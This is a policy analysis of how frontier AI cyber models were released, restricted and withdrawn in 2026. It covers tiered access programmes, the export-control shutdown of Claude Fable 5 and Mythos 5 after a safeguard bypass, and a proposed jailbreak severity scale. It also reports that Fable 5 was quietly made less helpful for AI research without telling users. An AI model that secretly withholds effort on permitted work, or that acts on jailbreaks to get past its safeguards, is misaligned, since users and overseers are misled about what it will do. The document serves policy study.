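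Anthropic responded to the June shutdown by making its safeguards even more cautious. It trained a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak that had worried the government, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage system for the later Claude Opus 5, in which a quick test checks every request and passes suspicious ones to a closer one. Opus 5 falls back less often than Fable 5 does on cyber requests. However, Anthropic also kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, so the company may have allowed more requests partly because the model was less dangerous.

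### Access for verified professionals

OpenAI instead gave people more freedom once they had proved who they were. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, described three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive and did not expect to be much more capable.

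OpenAI illustrated the levels with a publicly known flaw in web software. The standard model refused to write a program to exploit it. With trusted access, the model wrote the program and a vulnerable practice server to test it on, but refused to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also built a tool for the live target and tested it on a practice server.

Checking a user's identity does not show whether they have permission to attack a particular system. A qualified tester can still target a company that hasn't authorised the test, and a thief can use their account. From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins. It also said access should broaden as it gets better at confirming which systems people are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

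In September, the company used a similar split for Astra, a much stronger model. It announced a broad release but at first limited the model's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

On 6 October, Anthropic opened its own three-tier system and moved the Glasswing partners into the top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules.

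| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

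An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier can use it while Anthropic reviews their application for a higher one, so a slow review is less disruptive. Red Team reviews were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. The US government helps review every application for the top tier.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing it to officials for about a month. About 20 companies got the three models in the series, and the government had approved each company, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve individual customers. The Information had reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

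OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to it in the same announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company said this process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It described the preview as the best path to a wider release within weeks.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The models went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios reported that the administration had approved OpenAI's release, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted", and said that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

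The official was right that the executive order rules out using the new framework as a compulsory licence, so OpenAI could legally have refused the request. But it had an obvious reason to comply, because less than two weeks before Altman told staff about the request, the same administration had forced OpenAI's main rival to take its best models offline. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and receiving feedback from the government. That is looser than a formal licence, but the effect on a company left off the list would have been almost the same.

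The 13-day delay was short. On METR's trend, the tasks that the best models can manage grow about 9% longer in that time. The uncertainty may have done more harm, since customers could not plan around an unknown date. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

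The benefit to the public is less clear. OpenAI used the preview to learn whether its safeguards interfered with normal work and to keep looking for jailbreaks. CAISI published nothing about its tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra two weeks uncovered a problem. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, could identify flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

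### Who chooses, and who is left waiting

Critics complain most about the lack of rules. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules, and Roytburg and Nolan report a wider fear that companies cannot appeal decisions against them. In the GPT-5.6 preview, companies could not look up what would qualify them. Anthropic's original choice of Glasswing partners was not much clearer, because Anthropic explained the general idea but published no test that an applicant could pass.

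Anthropic's October programme partly addresses this problem by publishing criteria. A small testing firm can see that it needs, for example, a year-old business registration and two certified testers, and it can reapply seven days after a refusal. But Anthropic still decides who gets access, and may withdraw it "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic gives applicants for the top tier no target date for a decision. The government has published no comparable criteria for its own trusted partners.

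Published criteria also have a drawback, because an attacker can read them and set up a company that meets them. Identity checks, references and limits on the number of users make this harder. Secret criteria don't stop a determined impostor either, and they prevent honest applicants from preparing.

Anthropic's own figures give good support to the complaint about small defenders. The company wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At the time it had about 200 partners, or one for every thousand in need if the total is 200,000. Lindner also expected AI-assisted attacks to hurt smaller companies disproportionately.

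Anthropic's approach does help some people who are not on the list. When a partner repairs a widely used operating system, a village clinic that installs the update is safer without using the model itself. In August, Anthropic also widened access through security companies and offered open-source developers $35 million in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Since October, individual researchers have been able to apply for the lowest tier.

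The smallest organisations may need money and skilled staff more than permission to use the model. The think tank IAPS argues in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that many defenders of critical infrastructure lack the money and expertise to use such tools. Writers in Lawfare also call for deciding which defenders need help first and paying for skilled staff. A water company with one overworked technician cannot do much with a list of 500 software flaws. Giving that company access would remove the complaint about fairness but would not make its pumps much safer.

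Foreign defenders had a stronger case, because many needed access and had the staff to use it. On 4 May, euro-area finance ministers discussed Mythos, which no European government could use, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. Germany's central bank had called on the European Union to demand access so that banks could test themselves against attackers who might have the model. In mid-July, large British banks still had no date for getting access, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. The few banks in Britain that had access were mainly branches of American lenders.

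By then, 98 days had passed since the Mythos announcement, longer than the original 90-day review of American models, which the White House had cut to 30 days.

Some European officials thought waiting was sensible. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, warned that immediate broad access could itself endanger banks, because they might not be able to cope with everything the model found. The June expansion reached beyond the United States, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a report that it included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic said in July it had begun giving Mythos 5 to foreign organisations.

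The wait was meant to protect allies' systems from hackers, but it still worked against the administration's aim of having the world use American AI, because it could lead allies to turn to a competitor. Harriet Rees of Starling Bank, whom the British finance ministry had appointed as an adviser, responded by urging Britain to build its own models and work with AI companies in other countries, naming China and France.

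The last complaint is that access is given as a favour. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that security companies needed frontier models for their own products and were scrambling to get them. A developer that chooses among these companies can help one beat another. Officials are also tempted to treat access as a favour. The NSA was already using Mythos when officials reportedly worried about computing power for government use. That was a customer's concern about service, unrelated to whether 70 more companies could use the model safely.

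Anthropic's treatment of AI researchers shows how hard it can be to separate safety from self-interest. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately made the model less helpful for building advanced AI and did not tell users. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, and Anthropic soon changed the system so that users would know, but kept the restriction. Anthropic said it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from eroding America's advantage, but the restriction also hampers its American competitors.

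None of this proves that a company or an official has used access to reward a friend, but outsiders could not detect such favoritism without published criteria and a record of refusals. An independent body could check a sample of refusals in confidence, which would protect security details and give rejected applicants somewhere to complain.

All these disputes depend on the assumption that holding a model back gains useful time. Just Security argues that restriction gains only time, since other American companies and Chinese ones will develop similar abilities. That is a good reason to set an end date for each stage and use the interval for repairs. Skipping the stages is harder to justify, because even a few weeks can be enough to fix the worst flaws before attackers learn of them.

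### Models that stay inside the company

Developers may never release some models, even to trusted partners. On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said some employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

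The sources are anonymous, but there is public evidence of a gap between internal and released models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

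An unreleased model may be an exploratory version rather than a finished product that the company is withholding. In August, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company had no plans to release it and described it as one of many exploratory versions, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5, but the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

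Fast evaluation doesn't lead to fast deployment when a developer keeps a model for internal use. Delay is usually measured from the point when the developer has a version it would be willing to release, so it is never measured for these models. If CAISI cut its testing time from 30 days to two, and a company released every model it submitted the day after testing ended, the official record would look excellent. But if the company kept its best model internal for six months, METR's trend suggests that its staff could by then be giving AI tasks about three times as long as the public's models could manage.

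If the developer is holding the model back because it cannot control the model, it needs better safeguards or methods of control to close that gap. Quicker tests would only show whether it has them. Meanwhile, the model already poses a risk because staff are using it for real work on company systems. Unreleased models have caused some of the industry's worst security incidents, including a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

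A developer that keeps its strongest model to itself gains a growing advantage, since its researchers can use that model to build the next one while everyone else uses an older one. Some people in the industry suggest selling narrower products for science, mathematics or office work that draw on the withheld model without giving customers unrestricted use of it. This would spread some of the benefits, but evaluators would have to test both the product and the model behind it, and a good result for the product could easily hide a problem with the model.

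Officials could instead start counting from when a company's staff begin using a model heavily, whether or not a release is planned. They could also track the gap between the best model inside each company and the best one the public can use. Only the companies can currently measure that gap, and they would have to agree to disclose it.

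## Withdrawing a released model: the export controls of June 2026

Giving a model to trusted users first does not help if someone discovers a danger after general release. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can still switch it off. Anthropic did this on 12 June 2026, after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

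### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version without cyber safeguards, to vetted partners. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Several sources told Fox Business that officials had warned the company this release would be the first test of the new order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

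On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to say that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A White House official said the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof", according to the news story *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*.

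Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Anthropic's executives argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could produce the same results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm, and users had lost access by about 10pm.

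Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered people in other countries, such as staff at a London bank, and people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, such as a Canadian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's own office.

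Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, since an email address and a credit card do not show it. The order took effect immediately, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

### From shutdown to return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026). On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would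 have to do to get the order lifted.

On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials cared most about knowing who was using it.

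Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

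Anthropic published its own list of four commitments:

- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help with the testing.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
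- It will help write a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

The first two commitments are the most useful because they give officials a chance to find weaknesses before release and a regular way to hear about them afterwards. Anthropic acknowledged that the commitments partly reflect work it was already doing.

### How export controls reached a model on the internet

Exporters may need a licence for "technology" as well as for goods. The rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use certain goods or software, and sharing it can count as an export even if it never leaves the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Brazilian colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

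Officials usually publish lists of controlled items. But BIS, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, can also notify a single company that it now needs a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Early reports were vague about Lutnick's authority because the letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Two later legal readings, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, agree that the letter cited two provisions:

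- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

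The second provision fits a worldwide ban poorly, because it concerns particular countries and the order also applied to people from Britain and Canada. Under both provisions, it is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. A person using Fable 5 sends text and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated the use of software over the internet as outside export controls as long as nobody transferred source code or technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under the controls, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

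Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the order's legal basis plausible but uncertain. His *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three things the government might be controlling. The weights are the clearest case, but controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The model's answers might also count as technology if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. General access to the model is the hardest to bring within the rules.

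Commerce could argue that access lets foreign rivals copy the model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay replies that people can also reverse-engineer a compiled program, yet the rules do not treat showing one to a foreigner as a deemed export.

The American firm Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before a court had decided the case.

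### What the evidence showed

Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

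If these results are right, the shutdown did very little to keep attackers from getting the help Amazon had demonstrated, because they could download Kimi K2.7, which nobody can withdraw, and get the same help from it.

The comparison relies on Anthropic's own account, and the company had a lot of money at stake because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its accounts also differ slightly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company mentioned the exploit code only in its account of 30 June.

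Anthropic got some support from an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. After reading Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shared with her, she told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. She also said the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders normally need. Her judgment was based on the report, and she did not say she had repeated the tests.

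Weaker models also succeeded on Amazon's examples, which shows that those examples were not very dangerous, but the same technique might have worked on harder tasks that only Mythos 5 could do. Officials told Fox Business that the bypass gave access to Mythos 5's full cyber abilities, while Anthropic said it exposed none unique to that model. Testers could settle this by trying the technique on tasks only Mythos 5 can do, but neither side has published such a test.

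Anthropic reports that the new classifier it trained with the government's help stops over 99% of attempts to use the technique. The classifier also blocks some harmless coding requests from honest customers. If weaker models could do the same work, blocking those requests does little to protect the public. The classifier is more valuable if the officials were right about what else the technique could do.

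### What CAISI did

CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes the shutdown to a struggle among people close to the President, including Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic the Monday after the shutdown.

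Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave Congress a different impression in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a House member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that CAISI handles such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). These statements don't establish that CAISI recommended the order, or even that its findings supported it.

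Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published an account of the tests, so this too rests on Anthropic's word. If it is accurate, the government's experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led to the shutdown. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) says that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim that CAISI had done so.

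### The government's reasons and the reports of politics

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. In Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable, and acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. Sources close to Anthropic deny that the company refused.

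Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion when the two discussed the bypass and the controls. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had already revoked access for a global telecom firm that worried officials.

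These reasons call for different remedies. A new classifier can block the bypass, but it cannot strengthen federal networks or remove a suspicious customer who already has Mythos. Lutnick did not say which concern mattered most, so Anthropic could not know which problem it had to solve.

Several reports, relying mostly on anonymous sources, say that politics and personal dislike played a part. One source told Axios that Anthropic and the administration "speak in different languages" and that the dispute might come down to an "attitude fix". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei's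 hands-off role in the June talks helped reduce friction.

Sacks and a White House official both denied that the export controls were connected to the Pentagon dispute. Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. A California judge called it "unlawful retaliation" in August (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but a divided appeals court panel found in September that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither ruling concerned the export controls.

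The government's treatment of other companies is better evidence, but it is mixed. Commerce did not restrict GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said that model could produce the same results. An official explained that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so its concern about powerful models extended beyond Anthropic. Anthropic's own warnings may also have contributed to the government's decision. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, thought a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect the government to believe it.

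### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no real concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

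Assessors add up scores for four criteria to get the level. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer, its capability gain is zero and, under Anthropic's rules, scoring stops there. The table applies the scale to the June case, using Anthropic's evidence, and to a hypothetical universal jailbreak.

| Criterion | June bypass | Invented universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
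| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0, because weaker models did the same tasks | 4, because it greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack it helps with | Not scored | Highest, because it works for nearly all of them |
| Ease of weaponization: how little effort turns it into an attack | Not scored | Highest, because one prompt works the first time |
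| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get it | Not scored | Highest, because someone has posted it on a public forum |
| Result | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The invented case resembles one of Anthropic's own examples, a public prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks. Anthropic rated that example CJS-4, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

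The June result depends on the score for capability gain. If officials were right that the bypass unlocked abilities found only in Mythos, that score would be high and the other three scores would count. The discoverability score might be low, because the scale gives zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. However, Fox Business reported that five other companies had also found a workaround, so attackers might have found one too.

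The scale measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools already available, so the same jailbreak can become less serious over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw before then would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale is a sensible way to decide whether to withdraw one model, but it is a bad measure of the total danger, because the release of a powerful open-weight model would lower the scores of other models' jailbreaks while making the world less safe.

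Assessors can raise the final level above the calculated one but cannot lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the jailbreak. This prevents a low total from hiding one very dangerous result, but it also allows the kind of argument that the scale should settle.

Resilient Cyber objects that the scale leaves out what a model can reach. Jailbreaking a customer service chatbot matters much less than using the same technique to jailbreak an agent that controls a company's servers. It also doubts that people will trust a standard owned by the companies being assessed. The June case is a reason for distrust, since Anthropic's own incident gets the lowest possible score under Anthropic's draft. Adam Gleave, whose organisation tests models for developers, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure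 Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies contest the severity of findings and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes instead that CAISI and the NSA receive the reports, reproduce each attack and try it on other companies' models. They would also consider whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer or throughout a long task. This would make the assessment more independent of the developers, although both offices would still answer to the administration that might order a withdrawal.

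### What a sound withdrawal needs

Developers need to know what a fault is before they can fix it, so officials should say which tasks the model performed and why those tasks are dangerous, and give any secret details to staff with security clearances. The order did badly on this point. Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but not the technical finding behind it, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence by the time it shut the models down.

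Testers could have compared the model with others already available by running Amazon's examples on several of them before the order, or within a day or two after it. They could also have tried the technique on harder tasks. The administration said it had consulted the NSA but published no comparison, and the House members were still asking for one six days later.

Before shutting a model off completely, officials could ask for a fix, restrict certain tasks or limit access to verified users. The administration says it did ask for a fix. But Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier within the 90 minutes that Anthropic's source described, so withdrawal was the only realistic way to comply. Anthropic might instead have offered to send more coding requests to an older model over the weekend while both sides investigated.

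The order was also broader than the bypass required. Mythos 5's partners already had a version without the cyber safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. Commerce could have exempted approved partners on 12 June, as it did two weeks later. Suspicions about Chinese access might have justified checking those partners, but Lutnick's order cut off all foreign nationals without naming a suspect.

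An emergency order should expire unless officials renew it and give their reasons. This one applied "until further notice", so customers could not tell whether to wait for Fable 5 or rebuild their products around another model. Foreign governments learned that the US government could cut off an American model without warning. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) noted that the order conflicted with the administration's own programme to sell American AI to allies.

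Anthropic had to negotiate with Commerce, the department that had issued the order, and its customers' best hope was a lawsuit. Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, and that this letter had no interagency review. A small panel of technical experts from outside Commerce could have heard an appeal and examined the evidence within days, in secret if necessary.

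The government still had a reasonable case for acting before it knew all the facts. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that stood to lose money from a shutdown, and other companies had raised concerns too. If attackers had used Fable 5 to find unknown flaws over the weekend, they would still have known about those flaws after a shutdown on Monday. Officials also had good reason not to rely only on Anthropic's assurances about its own product.

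An example with invented figures shows the limits of this argument. Suppose a shutdown costs customers $10 million a day, and a truly dangerous jailbreak would cause $500 million of damage a day. The shutdown is worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that the jailbreak is that dangerous. Officials could easily have put the chance above 2% on the Friday evening. If tests over the next few days had lowered that estimate to 0.5%, the shutdown would have prevented an expected $2.5 million of damage a day at a cost of $10 million a day.

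A pause of a few days was therefore defensible, but the published evidence does not justify 18 days. Officials may have had secret evidence that would justify the longer pause. If the order had expired after a week, they would have had to show that evidence to a reviewer before keeping the models offline longer.

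## Learning from models in use

Before a release, testers spend days or weeks looking for dangers they have thought of. Afterwards, a popular model gets millions of requests, many for purposes the testers never considered. Some failures are also too rare for a test to catch. If a safeguard fails once in a million sessions, a test of 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of showing the failure. A service with ten million sessions a day will produce about ten such failures daily, though somebody still has to notice them.

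Companies also learn from use how often a safeguard interferes with legitimate work. In Anthropic's tests, safeguards cut the share of known software flaws that Claude Opus 4.8 could reproduce from nearly 80% to 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash*. That result does not measure how many engineers the same safeguards would turn away. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it admitted that the model's safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and planned to reduce the false alarms after launch.

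### What companies collect and what officials receive

The traffic itself is the richest record of how models are used. Anthropic's 30-day record for Fable 5 and the Mythos models includes people who reach them through another company's service. Anthropic promised not to train new models on this data or use it for anything except safety. The period matches the 30 days in Executive Order 14409, but a spokesperson told CyberScoop that the two are unrelated.

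Thirty days is short for an investigation. Word of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, leaked on 20 October 2026. A company with this policy could then search for earlier interest in those flaws only back to 20 September, although researchers had known about them since August.

Bug bounties help companies learn about flaws that outsiders find. On 30 June, Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock. Amazon's chief executive had told the government about the company's Fable 5 finding by phone, and a well-staffed channel might have let Amazon and Anthropic settle the matter first. But bounties mostly reveal jailbreaks found by honest people,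 because criminals have little reason to report ones that work.

Developers also write threat reports after they catch people misusing their models. The reports describe what those people tried and how the developer stopped them. They provide evidence of real misuse, which tests cannot provide, but include only the cases that the developer caught and chose to describe.

Incident reports explain failures, including accidental ones such as the British institute's testing incident in July. As Nguyen noted, no federal system collects these reports across American industries.

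Anthropic's commitments to the government show how much of this information one developer has agreed to pass on.

| Information | What officials receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Users' requests and the model's answers | No routine access | Nothing |
| Significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse | Quick notice | Whatever Anthropic publishes |
| Safeguards built in response | A chance to test them | Anthropic's summary |
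| Threat reports | An early copy | The published version |
| Software flaws the models find | Whatever Anthropic sends to the federal clearinghouse | Usually an advisory once a patch exists |

Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and it has not promised officials the figures they need to calculate how often jailbreak attempts succeed. An official who hears of ten jailbreaks cannot tell whether they came from a thousand attempts or a billion.

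### The federal clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in voluntary partnership with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the clearinghouse is to keep scanners from duplicating each other's work, find and confirm flaws, decide which matter most, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

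The administration unveiled the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (White House, 2026) said the system had already begun to receive and rank flaws. The announcement gave no figures, and the government appears to have published no count since of flaws received or fixed. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some use in helping organisations decide what to patch first.

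Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury but works through a platform that CISA already used to handle reports of flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the initiative mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything. At the launch, the administration had not said who would run it day to day.

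A company that has found a flaw without a fix may hesitate to tell the government. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said companies needed clearer legal protection when they report voluntarily. The main protections came from a 2015 law. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned in July that the law was due to expire on 30 September.

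The clearinghouse is also an attractive target, because anyone who broke in would get a sorted list of unpatched flaws. Siskind and Ummettala (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, called for strict access controls and constant monitoring from the start.

Small organisations could gain the most, because a town's water department cannot search its own software for flaws. But Gold Eagle was not open to the public at launch, and it was unclear who would be allowed to use it, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*.

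### What restricted models found, and what people fixed

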